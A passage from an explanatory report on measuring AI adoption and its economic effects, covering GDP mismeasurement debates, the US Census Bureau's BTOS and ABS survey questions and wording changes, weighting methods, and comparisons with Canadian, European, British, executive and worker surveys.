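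In the family's case, a lower GDP figure is correct as a measure of production, because fewer lawyers did produce fewer wills. Coyle and Poquiz accept that the gap reflects a known limitation of GDP as a measure of welfare. So falling legal output would not show that AI had made people worse off.

### Whether the errors have grown

Economists have also blamed mismeasurement for weak productivity growth before AI. Sceptics reply that mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the error increased. American labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. If statisticians missed half a point of growth in both periods, the true rates were 3.3% and 1.8%, and growth still slowed by 1.5 points.

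In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found little evidence that mismeasurement explained the slowdown. Computer and software prices were already poorly measured before it began, when the country made more of its own computer hardware, so correcting them raised growth at least as much before the slowdown as after it. Syverson (2017), one of the economists behind the J-curve, also rejected mismeasurement as the main cause in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*. He calculated that the slowdown had cost about $3 trillion a year in output by 2015, far more than most estimates of the value of free internet services. Productivity had also slowed in many other countries, whether or not they used information technology heavily.

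The J-curve estimates don't overturn this conclusion. Corrected TFP was 11.3% above the official level by the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it in 2017, so most of the unmeasured gain had built up before the slow years began.

Spending on AI has risen so quickly that it could produce a growing measurement error, but mismeasured software prices alone are unlikely to hide much growth. Software investment was about 2.4% of the American economy in 2024. Official figures would understate annual GDP growth by one percentage point only if the price index understated the yearly fall in software prices by around 40 percentage points, six times Fleming's estimate. No similar limit can be calculated for training and reorganisation, because nobody knows how much firms spend on them. Under the J-curve formula, though, even hidden investment worth 5% of output would conceal no growth if it stayed at the same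 level every year.

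## How does the US Census Bureau count the firms that use AI?

The Census Bureau asks firms directly whether they use AI, mainly through two surveys, because neither industry codes nor the national accounts record this. The Annual Business Survey (ABS) is large and detailed, but its results come out about two years late and it has AI questions only in some years. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) has a few simple questions and gives a new figure every two weeks. In BTOS responses from autumn 2026, about a quarter of American employers reported using AI. The Bureau changed the question twice within a year, which makes it harder to establish how fast that share has grown.

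### A slow survey and a fast one

The Census Bureau runs the Annual Business Survey (ABS) with the National Science Foundation's statistical centre. It sends the survey to about 300,000 firms in most years and about 850,000 in years ending in 2 or 7, according to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025). The long form also covers a firm's owners, research and innovation, so researchers can study which kinds of firm adopt AI. They can also match the answers to the Bureau's records of each firm's employment and revenue.

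The first AI questions appeared in the 2018 ABS, which covered 2017. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of five related technologies, which included machine learning and voice recognition. The 2019 ABS asked about artificial intelligence by name, for 2016–2018, and 3.2% of firms reported using it. Of those firms, 54% had adopted AI to automate tasks, about 15% reported that it had increased their number of workers, and fewer than 10% reported a decrease.

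The Bureau repeated the first set of questions in 2021 and many of the second set in 2023. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, Nathan Goldschlag notes that the 2023 answers described 2020–2022 and came out in autumn 2024. By then ChatGPT had been available for nearly two years, but the answers covered only its first month.

The BTOS gives up detail for speed. The Bureau divides its sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels of roughly 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks and returns to each panel every 12 weeks for a year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Most questions ask only whether something rose, fell or stayed the same, and the average business finishes in about nine minutes. Replying is voluntary, and Goldschlag puts the response rate at 10–15%, so each two-week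 figure comes from roughly 20,000 to 30,000 businesses.

Each firm gives one answer for all its domestic locations and subsidiaries, following the instructions in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire. The core questions don't cover how much a firm spends on AI. The Bureau plans to ask about that in a different survey.

### The new question of November 2025

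When the Bureau added AI to the BTOS in autumn 2023, it asked firms about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. On 17 November 2025, the Bureau replaced "in producing goods or services" with "in any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives both versions. The possible answers remained "yes", "no" and "do not know".

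The question's original wording focused on production rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A bank that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered "no" under that wording and "yes" under the new one. The measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17% after the change. Very little of this increase was new adoption, since the rate had taken two years to rise about six percentage points under the old wording.

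It is safest to present the figures as two separate series, so that analysts can compare growth within each one. Poleg's *Firms using AI* does this in a chart with a visible break. Under the broader wording, the rate rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. Comparing the last result under the old wording with October 2026 would show a rise of almost 15 points in about a year, but around half of that would come from the new wording.

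Adjusting the old series to match the new one doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the method. The first new reading was about 1.73 times the last old one, and multiplying the 3.7% for September 2023 by this ratio gives 6.4%. The first new reading was also 7.3 percentage points higher than the last old one, and adding this difference to 3.7% gives 11.0%. Multiplying assumes that AI use outside production always grew in proportion to use in production, while adding assumes that the difference never changed. Choosing between them would require answers to both wordings from similar firms at the same time. The old figures still provide a lower limit, because production is one of a firm's functions and a firm that answered "yes" to the narrow question should also answer "yes" to the broad one.

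### "Super Intelligence" and the latest readings

The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026. The question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a bracketed note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The change follows Executive Order 14434, President Trump's instruction on terminology. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the State Department has also applied the new term to its emails, speeches and websites.

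A manager who missed the note in brackets might take "super intelligence" to mean something more advanced than an office chatbot and answer "no". The national figures show no large effect from such misreadings so far. The rate fell only slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%, in the first survey with the new term, and a different panel of businesses answered each time. It was 25.0% in the next survey, which covers 19 October to 1 November 2026 and is the latest in Kent Applied's table.

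Because the survey rotates among six panels of firms, the rate from any single survey is unreliable. Early in 2026, the measured rate fell from 18.9% in one survey to 17.5% in the next, but the two surveys covered different panels. The second panel's rate had been 17.3% when it last answered 12 weeks earlier, so AI use in that group had barely changed. Averaging six consecutive surveys includes every panel once and removes most of this noise.

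Even a decline over several surveys can mislead. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Under the broader wording, Willison's six-survey average for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

Kent Applied and the Census Bureau's article give different dates for the same national rate of 19.8%. Kent Applied uses 19 April 2026, the end of the two weeks that businesses were describing, while the article uses 3 May, the end of the two weeks in which they replied.

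### A rate for firms and a rate for employment

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions to the BTOS, first in the winter of 2023–24 and again from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered during the second round, a response rate of around 10%, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. In that period, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but the employment-weighted rate was 32%. The two rates answer different questions:

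firm-weighted rate = firms using AI ÷ all firms

employment-weighted rate = employees of firms using AI ÷ employees of all firms

To see how much they can differ, suppose an economy has 950 firms with 10 employees each and 50 firms with 400 each, and that 16% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones use AI.

| | Firms | Firms using AI | Employees | Employees of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
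| Small firms | 950 | 152 | 9,500 | 1,520 |
| Large firms | 50 | 20 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| All firms | 1,000 | 172 | 29,500 | 9,520 |

The adoption rate is 17.2% when every firm counts equally (172 ÷ 1,000) and 32.3% when firms are weighted by employment (9,520 ÷ 29,500). Small firms largely determine the first rate because there are so many of them, and the 50 large firms largely determine the second because they employ two-thirds of the workers.

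The two rates can also grow at very different speeds. If ten more small firms adopted AI, the firm rate would rise to 18.2% and the employment-weighted rate to 32.6%. If ten more large firms adopted it instead, the firm rate would again be 18.2%, but the employment-weighted rate would rise to 45.8%. The firm rate is better for measuring how many businesses have tried AI, while the employment-weighted rate is better for judging how many people work somewhere that uses it.

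Neither rate gives the share of workers who use AI themselves. If one team of five uses AI at a firm with 400 employees, all 400 count towards the employment-weighted rate. Finding out how many people use it requires a survey of workers.

Actual adoption is similar across firms with fewer than 50 employees and rises steadily with size above that. Willison's averages for October 2026 are between 21% and 24% for each group of firms below 50 employees, with firms of one to four employees slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. Dinlersoz and colleagues suggest that recent AI tools may suit small firms better than earlier systems, which depended on large amounts of data.

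### What firms use AI for

The second supplement listed 15 business functions. Firms that used AI did so most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses, which helps explain why the old question, which mentioned only the production of goods or services, missed so many users. Most firms that used AI (57%) reported using it in three or fewer functions.

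Use was much higher among very large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate of 50–60% for these firms, or 60–70% when weighted by employment.

The Bureau also asked whether employees used AI in any work-related task. They did in 23% of firms, which accounted for 41% of employment. Only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, so employees in at least 5% of firms appear to have used it without the firm adopting it. Part of this difference may arise because the worker question covers the previous six months and the core question covers only two weeks. Bonney and colleagues also find that some firms had adopted AI but reported no use in workers' tasks, so neither figure includes all AI use.

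The 23% figure is likely too low, especially for large firms. A manager answering the survey for a large bank may not know if an employee uses a chatbot, while the owner of a five-person shop probably does.

Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, about half for searching for information, 47% for document analysis and 13% for coding, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Tabarrok also reports that 64% of AI-using firms had made no changes to the business in order to use it, about 15% had trained existing staff and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

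### Reported effects on tasks and employment

According to Tabarrok, 44% of AI-using firms reported that AI supplemented work an employee already did, 10% that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it introduced a new task. Bonney and colleagues report that 91% used AI to supplement employees' work, including 66% that used it only for this. The two sets of figures are consistent if Bonney and colleagues' percentages exclude firms that reported no effect on tasks. In that case, roughly half of AI-using firms reported none of the three effects.

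The Bureau also asked how AI had affected total employment over six months. Tabarrok compares the answers from the two supplements:

| Effect of AI on the firm's total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Did not change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Firms that answered "no" to AI use in every function skipped this question, so the 2% reporting a decrease is a share of firms that used AI or weren't sure. Those reporting a decrease would be well under 1% of all firms. The answers were similar when Tabarrok weighted them by employment. They show only the direction of the change, so a firm that cut one job and a firm that cut a thousand give the same answer. They are also accurate only if managers know what employment would have been without AI.

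Comparisons between the two supplements are less reliable than the figures within each. The second supplement covered use in any function, so it probably included many firms whose use was too light to count in the first. These firms would be less likely to report job losses, new training or other changes, so including them could lower the average effect of AI even if its effect on heavier users had grown.

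Between the Census Bureau's first and second AI supplements, the share of AI-using firms reporting that AI had taken over any employee tasks fell from about a quarter to 10%. Among those firms, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, which Tabarrok takes as a sign of growing substitution. But multiplying the two shares for each supplement gives the share of all AI-using firms with a large number of replaced tasks, which barely changed, from about 0.6% to 0.7%. The Bureau also revised the task question between the supplements.

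Employment decreases were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and made more operational investments to support it. Once Bonney and colleagues took those two factors into account, the number of worker tasks that involved AI had no significant link to employment decreases. This suggests that a firm that builds AI into its operations may differ from one whose staff use it to draft emails. AI may not have caused the decreases, because a firm that is already reorganising may both reduce its staff and buy AI. Firms with broader AI use also reported better commercial performance, but either could have led to the other.

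### Shifting definitions and "don't know"

The change of wording in November 2025 was unusual mainly because it was so visible. Earlier Census surveys also used different definitions, periods and sets of answers. Much of the following comparison comes from Highfill and Samuels, who had to combine several of them:

| Survey | Period covered | AI described as | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS 2019 | 2016–2018 | A branch of computer science, with a definition | Did not use; tested; low, moderate or high use; don't know |
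| ABS 2022 | 2021 | Examples such as machine learning and reasoning | A lot; somewhat; a little; not at all |
| ABS 2023 | 2020–2022 | Same definition as in 2019 | Not applicable; not tested or used; tested; used; don't know |
| BTOS 2023 | Last two weeks | Systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence | Yes; no; do not know |

To compare the years, Highfill and Samuels counted any positive answer as use, even if the firm had only tested AI. By this measure, use rose from 3.4% in 2018 to 5.2% in 2022 and then fell to 4.4% in 2023. The fall is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI, because it coincides with the switch from the ABS to the BTOS as the data source. A firm that tested AI once in 2020 could count as a user in the 2023 ABS, whereas the BTOS covered only the previous two weeks.

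More specific questions can also raise the reported rate of AI use. When the Census Bureau gave factory managers a list of functions in which they might use AI, 23% of plants reported some use in 2021. Under a narrower definition similar to the one in the ABS, the figure was 13%. Managers may not think of an automatic inspection camera as AI unless the question mentions it.

Many firms don't know whether they use AI. Their share in the Annual Business Survey (ABS) rose from 6.7% for 2018 to 24.6% for 2022. The increase could reflect AI features hidden inside ordinary software, confusion over the definition of AI, or a change in the list of possible answers. For 2022, almost five times as many firms were unsure as reported using AI.

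The 2022 adoption rate was 5.2% if none of the uncertain firms used AI and 29.8% if all of them did. Excluding these firms gives a rate of 6.9% (5.2 ÷ 75.4). Excluding uncertain firms from the 2018 figure as well gives 3.6%, so the increase over the four years becomes 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.8.

Census researchers have not always treated "don't know" answers the same way. Dinlersoz and colleagues note that the main studies using the Annual Business Survey (ABS) leave them out, while those using the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) keep them in the total. Leaving them out would raise the BTOS rate of AI use in early 2024 from 5.4% to 6.0%. "Don't know" answers remain common. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses answered "yes" and 63.0% "no" in the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026, so about 9% gave neither answer.

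### Firms that don't reply and figures that don't appear

About nine in ten businesses did not respond to the 2025–26 supplement, so its results depend on whether those that did were typical. The Census Bureau told businesses in the introduction that the supplement included questions about their use of AI. Firms interested in AI may have been more willing to spend 20 minutes on it, while others may have decided that it was not relevant to them.

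Suppose 18% of firms use AI and they are one and a half times as likely to reply as other firms. Users would then make up about 25% of the replies. If they were only two-thirds as likely to reply, they would make up about 13%. Statisticians can correct for differences in size or industry between firms that reply and firms that don't, but this wouldn't remove the error if AI users were more willing to reply than similar firms in the same industry. The confidence intervals published with the BTOS don't cover this error either, because they reflect sampling uncertainty. If the error stayed constant over time, it would distort the estimated level of AI use more than the trend.

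The sector and state figures are less reliable and less complete than the national one. In health care and social assistance, the measured rate rose from 18.1% to 21.4% between the first two surveys under the broader wording, but that many firms are unlikely to have adopted AI in two weeks. According to Goldschlag, the Bureau withholds about 28% of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

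The Bureau counts a firm with establishments in more than one NAICS sector in the national total but leaves it out of every sector total. If a bank moved its AI modellers to a separate office that the Bureau coded as computer services, the finance figures could leave out the whole bank. In spring 2026, the BTOS rate of AI use was 33.9% in finance and insurance, 39.7% in information and about 14% in retail. These rates may understate AI use in each sector, because firms that span several sectors are often large, and large firms adopt AI more often.

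### Expected and actual use

The BTOS also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (July 2026), Highfill and Samuels compared the answers with the usage rates businesses reported six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. In September 2023, 6.3% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, but only 5.4% were using it by February 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and TechInformed reports that just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026.

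The forecasts were within two percentage points of actual use on average, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary of the paper. An error of that size matters much more when 5% of firms use AI than when 20% do. Accuracy also varied greatly by industry. In late 2025, businesses in finance and professional services still underestimated how quickly their sectors would adopt AI.

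Highfill and Samuels suggest that businesses may be learning to judge where AI is useful to them, but they want a longer series to confirm this. Later figures support their caution. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share of businesses that expected to be using AI six months later never exceeded about 23%, but the actual rate had reached 24.6% by early October.

A national forecast can also be accurate when many individual firms' forecasts are wrong. If 20 out of 100 firms expect to use AI, but only ten of them do and 11 others adopt it unexpectedly, the forecast of 20% is close to the actual rate of 21%. Forecasts from before November 2025 can't be tested against results from after it, because the wording of the question changed. A business that answered in summer 2025 was predicting its use of AI in production, while the result six months later covered every function.

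The same paper compares firms' reasons for adopting AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity later grew faster in industries where many adopters wanted to expand their range of goods or services. In industries where many adopters wanted to automate tasks, the contribution from labour was not smaller by a statistically significant amount, but these industries used more capital and bought fewer services from other businesses. The paper compares whole industries, and only a few per cent of firms in them used AI at the time, so any effect on the adopters themselves would be hard to detect.

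## Why do adoption figures differ between countries and data sources?

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025 that put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, the 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs, and the 78% is the share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI. These measures would differ even if the surveys were perfect, but the gaps are too wide for that to be the whole explanation. Gaps just as wide appear between British surveys in which firms answer nearly the same question.

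### The main figures

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's BTOS. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked Americans about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly survey of senior executives.

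The other figures in the table come from official business surveys: the EU's annual survey of firms' use of information technology, the fortnightly Business Insights and Conditions Survey from Britain's ONS, and the survey behind Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026).

| Survey | Adoption rate | Unit and weighting | What counts as using AI | Period | Smallest firms included |
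|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: BTOS | 18%, later 25% | Firms, counted equally | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | December 2025, late October 2026 | One employee |
| Canada: Survey on Business Conditions | 19.2% | Businesses, counted equally | AI used to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months | April–May 2026 | One employee |
| EU: information technology survey | 20% | Firms, counted equally | Any AI technology on a list | 2025 | Ten employees |
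| UK: Business Insights and Conditions Survey | 35% | Firms, counted equally | Any AI technology on a list | June 2026 | Ten employees |
| US: RPS | 41% | Individual workers | Generative AI used for the job | November 2025 | Not applicable |
| US: SBU | 78% | Firms, weighted by employees | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | November 2025 | One employee |

Adoption is growing so fast that a difference of a few months can distort a comparison. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports the EU rate from Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, as 19.95% in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. No EU-wide rate for 2026 appears to have been published by early December 2026, but the German and Finnish statistical agencies have published national rates. Germany's rose from 26% to 37% within a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte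 Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Finland's rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Comparing Canada's 2026 rate with the EU's 2025 rate would therefore overstate Canada's adoption relative to the EU's.

Comparisons within the EU are safer because member states take part in a common survey. Its list of technologies includes text mining, speech recognition and the generation of written or spoken language, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives 2025 adoption rates from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Survey design is unlikely to explain much of a gap that large. Comparing industries over time is harder because countries are moving to new industry codes. Statistics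 Finland adopted its new classification on the day it published the 2026 results.

The OECD assembles national results like these for its international comparisons. Its figures therefore inherit many of the differences in wording, period and coverage.

### The United States and Canada

The United States and Canada reported similar adoption rates in spring 2026, but they used different definitions of AI use. The BTOS rate, 19.8% in mid-April, covered AI use in any business function. Statistics Canada's rate, 19.2% in a survey that ran from 1 April to 6 May, covered only AI use in producing goods or delivering services.

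The BTOS used a similarly narrow wording until November 2025, when switching to the broader one raised its rate from about 10% to 17.3%. Reducing the April figure by the same ratio gives an American rate of 11.4% under the narrow wording, and reducing it by the same number of percentage points gives 12.5%. By these estimates, Canada was about seven or eight percentage points ahead.

The surveys also cover different periods. A Canadian firm that last used AI in the previous summer counts as a user, but an American firm must have used it in the past two weeks. This difference could explain the whole gap of seven or eight points only if between a third and two-fifths of Canadian firms counted as AI users had not used it recently. Data from the RPS suggest that this share is too high. In November 2025, 40.7% of American workers reported using generative AI for their jobs, and 35.2% had done so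 in the previous week, so about one user in seven had not used it that week. If the same were true of Canadian firms, the longer period would explain less than three points of the gap. This is only a rough guide, however, because firms might use AI in production more sporadically than workers use chatbots.

Canada could therefore still have a real lead of several points, even though the headline rates are nearly equal. Rates from a year earlier, when the questions were worded similarly, support this. Canada's was 12.2% in the second quarter of 2025, and the BTOS rate was about 9% in June. Much of the apparent US growth since then came from the new question, so comparing only the headline figures for the two years would make the United States seem to have caught up.

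Response rates also differed. Statistics Canada received answers from 44% of the businesses it sampled (9,251 of 21,105), while the BTOS usually gets answers from 10–15%. AI enthusiasts are therefore less likely to skew the Canadian rate. That rate rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026, and the trend is also easier to interpret because all three figures cover the same kind of use.

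### British surveys that agree by accident

Surveys with similar overall adoption rates can differ on adoption among firms that consider AI applicable to them. Coyle and Poquiz compare a 2023 ONS survey of management practices with a 2024 survey by Britain's science department, DSIT. About 20% of firms in the ONS survey were using or testing AI, as were 19% in the DSIT survey. But 60% of firms in the ONS survey said AI was not applicable to them, compared with 51% in the DSIT survey. Among firms that considered AI applicable, 50% were using or testing it in the ONS survey and 39% in the DSIT survey.

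These percentages count each response equally, and large firms usually make up a bigger share of a sample than of the economy. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) lists a rate of 9% for the same ONS survey in its review of earlier estimates. Weighting probably explains much of the difference between 9% and 20%, and leaving out firms that were only testing AI may explain some of the rest.

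A rate can also look high because it leaves out the firms least likely to use AI. DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 41% of businesses that handled digitised data used AI for at least one purpose. Only 86% of businesses handled such data. If none of the others used AI, the rate for all businesses was about 35%.

That happens to match the ONS rate for firms with ten or more employees in June 2026, but the two sources disagree about large firms. DSIT reports that 82% of large businesses use AI, while ONS reports 49% for businesses with at least 250 employees. Large firms are nearly certain to handle digitised data, so DSIT's restriction to firms that do can explain little of this gap. Asking about purposes may remind managers of systems they overlook when reading a list of technologies. One of the samples may also be unrepresentative.

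The ONS survey leaves out finance and insurance, along with farming, energy and public services, so it would not include the bank with the chatbot, the fraud model and the free assistant. Excluding banks and insurers probably has a small effect on the share of firms using AI, because they are a small part of all firms. It would matter more for an employment-weighted rate.

Surveys by other organisations often report higher rates. The British Chambers of Commerce found that 54% of firms used AI, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026), although about 94% of respondents were small or medium-sized. The ONS rate for firms with fewer than ten employees was 28% three months later. Firms interested in AI were probably more willing to answer a survey about it.

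*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports an AI adoption rate of 42% among small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU firms, about twice Eurostat's rate for 2025. The survey behind the 42% figure also counted "algorithmic management", which covers digital systems for scheduling or monitoring staff that may not involve AI.

### What executives report

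Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. AI use was highest in the United States (78% of firms, the SBU figure), followed by Britain (71%), Germany (65%) and Australia (59%). A firm counted as a user if its executive selected at least one of seven options: text generation with large language models, visual content creation, machine learning for data, machine learning for images, robotics, autonomous vehicles, or "other".

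In the American and British surveys, researchers recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions, and do not pay them. This avoids a serious problem with paid online surveys of executives, where impostors can make up a large share of respondents. Sponsorship by central banks also makes executives more willing to take part. Yotzov and colleagues show that the American and British panels have tracked national output and employment well for a decade, but such panels could still over-represent firms interested in new technology.

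The SBU results show how much definitions and weighting matter when the respondents stay the same:

| | Any of the seven technologies | Text generation with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm in the sample counts equally | 69.4% | 46.4% |
| Firms weighted by employees | 78% | 54% |

The broader definition adds about 23 points and the weighting adds about eight. Weighting has a fairly small effect here because the SBU sample already contains many large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 27% of that sample, compared with 2% of BTOS responses and 0.9% of American firms.

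British data can help test whether definitions and weighting explain the gap between executive and official surveys, because ONS uses nearly the same list of technologies as the executive survey. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that about 25% of businesses used AI in late December 2025, while 71% of the British executives reported use at around that time. Weighting the ONS answers by employment would raise the rate, but probably to well below 71%, since even among the largest businesses it was only 49% six months later. At least 20 percentage points of the gap therefore seem to come from who answers and how they interpret the question, or from the industries that ONS leaves out.

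Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the government form, but they may also apply a lower standard for what counts. About 72% of the executives in the four countries used AI themselves, most commonly for no more than an hour a week. An executive who occasionally drafts a speech with a chatbot can reasonably tick "text generation", while a colleague answering the ONS survey might not think of the speech. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, security worries may have made respondents less likely to report it.

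The choice of survey can reverse the ranking of countries. According to official figures for 2025, 26% of German firms used AI, compared with 18% of American firms in December. In surveys of executives, the United States led by 13 points. Germany's official rate excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which may explain part of its lead, since Allen finds that the smallest American firms used AI clearly less often than those with 20 or more employees. The American lead in the executive surveys may also be overstated. If the German executive survey gives every firm equal weight, the fairer comparison is with the SBU's 69.4%, which reduces the lead to about four points.

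Surveys of workers support the executives' ranking. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of American workers reported using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. According to the ONS's summary of the results, the rate was around 36% in Britain and lower in Germany. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* concludes that measurement is the main reason firm surveys conflict. The official German lead over the United States is therefore weak evidence that German businesses are ahead.

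### What workers report

The Real-Time Population Survey, which usually gets 5,000–6,000 responses, asks people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Workers can report free assistants but are less likely to report AI built into other software, and the question leaves out older systems such as a bank's fraud-detection model.

The RPS also provides a check on surveys of firms. If 41% of workers use AI, more than 41% must work somewhere with an AI user, because many users have colleagues who don't use it. For example, if half the staff used AI at some workplaces and nobody used it at the rest, 82% of workers would work somewhere with AI use.

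The BTOS results for the same winter are hard to reconcile with the RPS figure. Firms that reported any AI use by their employees accounted for only 41% of employment, so practically everyone at those firms would have to use AI for the two surveys to agree. The surveys cover slightly different populations, since the RPS includes government employees and the self-employed, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the BTOS misses a good deal of informal use, that the RPS overstates use, or both.

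Other surveys of workers give some support to the RPS, which found that 12% of workers used generative AI every day, or about 29% of those who used it at all. A survey by Hartley and others, which Allen cites, put daily use at 33% of users in December 2025. A Gallup survey found that only 8% of all workers used AI daily, but that was in mid-2025, several months before the RPS figure.

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education in May and June 2026. This is much higher than the 36% in the research by Bick and colleagues, partly because the ONS figure includes use for education and is not limited to generative AI.

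Much of this use appears to be light. Only 10% of British firms with ten or more employees that used AI described their use as extensive, and 15% said more than half of their employees used it in their daily work. The average number of AI technologies such firms used rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6 between September 2023 and June 2026, while the share of firms using AI nearly tripled. The number of technologies is an imperfect measure of intensity, as ONS cautions, since a firm that uses a language model for everything still counts as using only one.

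### From 18% to 78%

Allen thinks the most likely main reason for the gap between the BTOS and the SBU is that their samples differ and adoption is higher at large firms. Weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's BTOS rate from 18% to 32%. This accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap, which suggests that weighting explains less than Allen's account implies.

Definitions could account for another 24 points, the difference between the SBU's rates for language models and for all seven technologies, but only if BTOS respondents think mainly of chatbots when they read "artificial intelligence". The BTOS question is also meant to cover machine learning and other systems, so a manager's failure to count an automatic inspection camera is an error in the BTOS rather than a difference in what the surveys are meant to measure.

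A gap of about 22 points remains between the BTOS rate of 32% and the SBU rate of 54% for language models alone, even though both rates are employment-weighted and the SBU's definition is now the narrower one. Part of the gap may arise because the BTOS covers two weeks, while the SBU covers current use in general. Allen also suggests that BTOS respondents may still assume that the question refers to substantial use, as it originally did. The rest is likely to be error, either because BTOS respondents don't know about AI use elsewhere in the firm or because the firms in the SBU panel are unusually keen on AI. In late 2025, 10–11% of BTOS respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI, so these answers can explain only part of the gap.

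The size of each error can't be determined from any one survey, but the surveys together narrow the range. If the RPS is roughly right, well over 41% of American workers were employed somewhere with at least some AI use in late 2025. Allen treats the SBU's 78% as an upper limit on access to AI at work. The BTOS employment-weighted rate of 32% is probably too low as a measure of any AI use, although it may be closer to the share of workers employed by firms that have deliberately adopted AI.

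The sources agree much more on how industries rank than on their adoption rates. At the end of 2025, the information sector had the highest rate among the industries that Allen lists in both the BTOS (37%) and the RPS (70%), and accommodation and food services had the lowest (8% and 21%). Finance and professional services were near the top in both. Information and finance also led in Canada. However, Allen points out that industry codes put drug companies in manufacturing and life-science laboratories in professional services, so the figures for health care leave out some businesses that probably use AI heavily.

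### Payment records and conversation logs

Payment records don't depend on managers knowing or remembering what their firm uses. Ramp, an American company that supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes an index of the share of its customers that pay for AI products, based on their transactions. Such records can show when a firm first paid an AI company, how much it spent and whether it later cancelled. Analysts can also update the figures quickly without a survey.

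Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and firms that choose a young technology company to manage their spending may also buy other new software early. Some of these customers' AI purchases will be missing from the data, because a firm may pay through another bank or buy AI as part of a larger software or cloud contract. Free use is missing too, because it involves no payment. On the other hand, a firm of 500 people can count as an adopter after buying a single $20 subscription for one employee, even if nobody uses it.

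AI companies' usage logs record what people asked a model to do, including people who use it for free, but often not where those people work. Goldschlag warns that workers may not know when software contains AI. Logs can record some of this use because the software still has to call a model, but the company that runs the model may see only the software supplier, not the supplier's customers.

The bank's three uses of AI show what each source would miss:

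| AI at the bank | Survey of firms | Survey of workers | Payment records | AI company's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot from a software company | Yes, if the manager thinks of it as AI | Only if staff use it themselves | A payment to the software company, perhaps not recognisable as AI | Requests from the software company |
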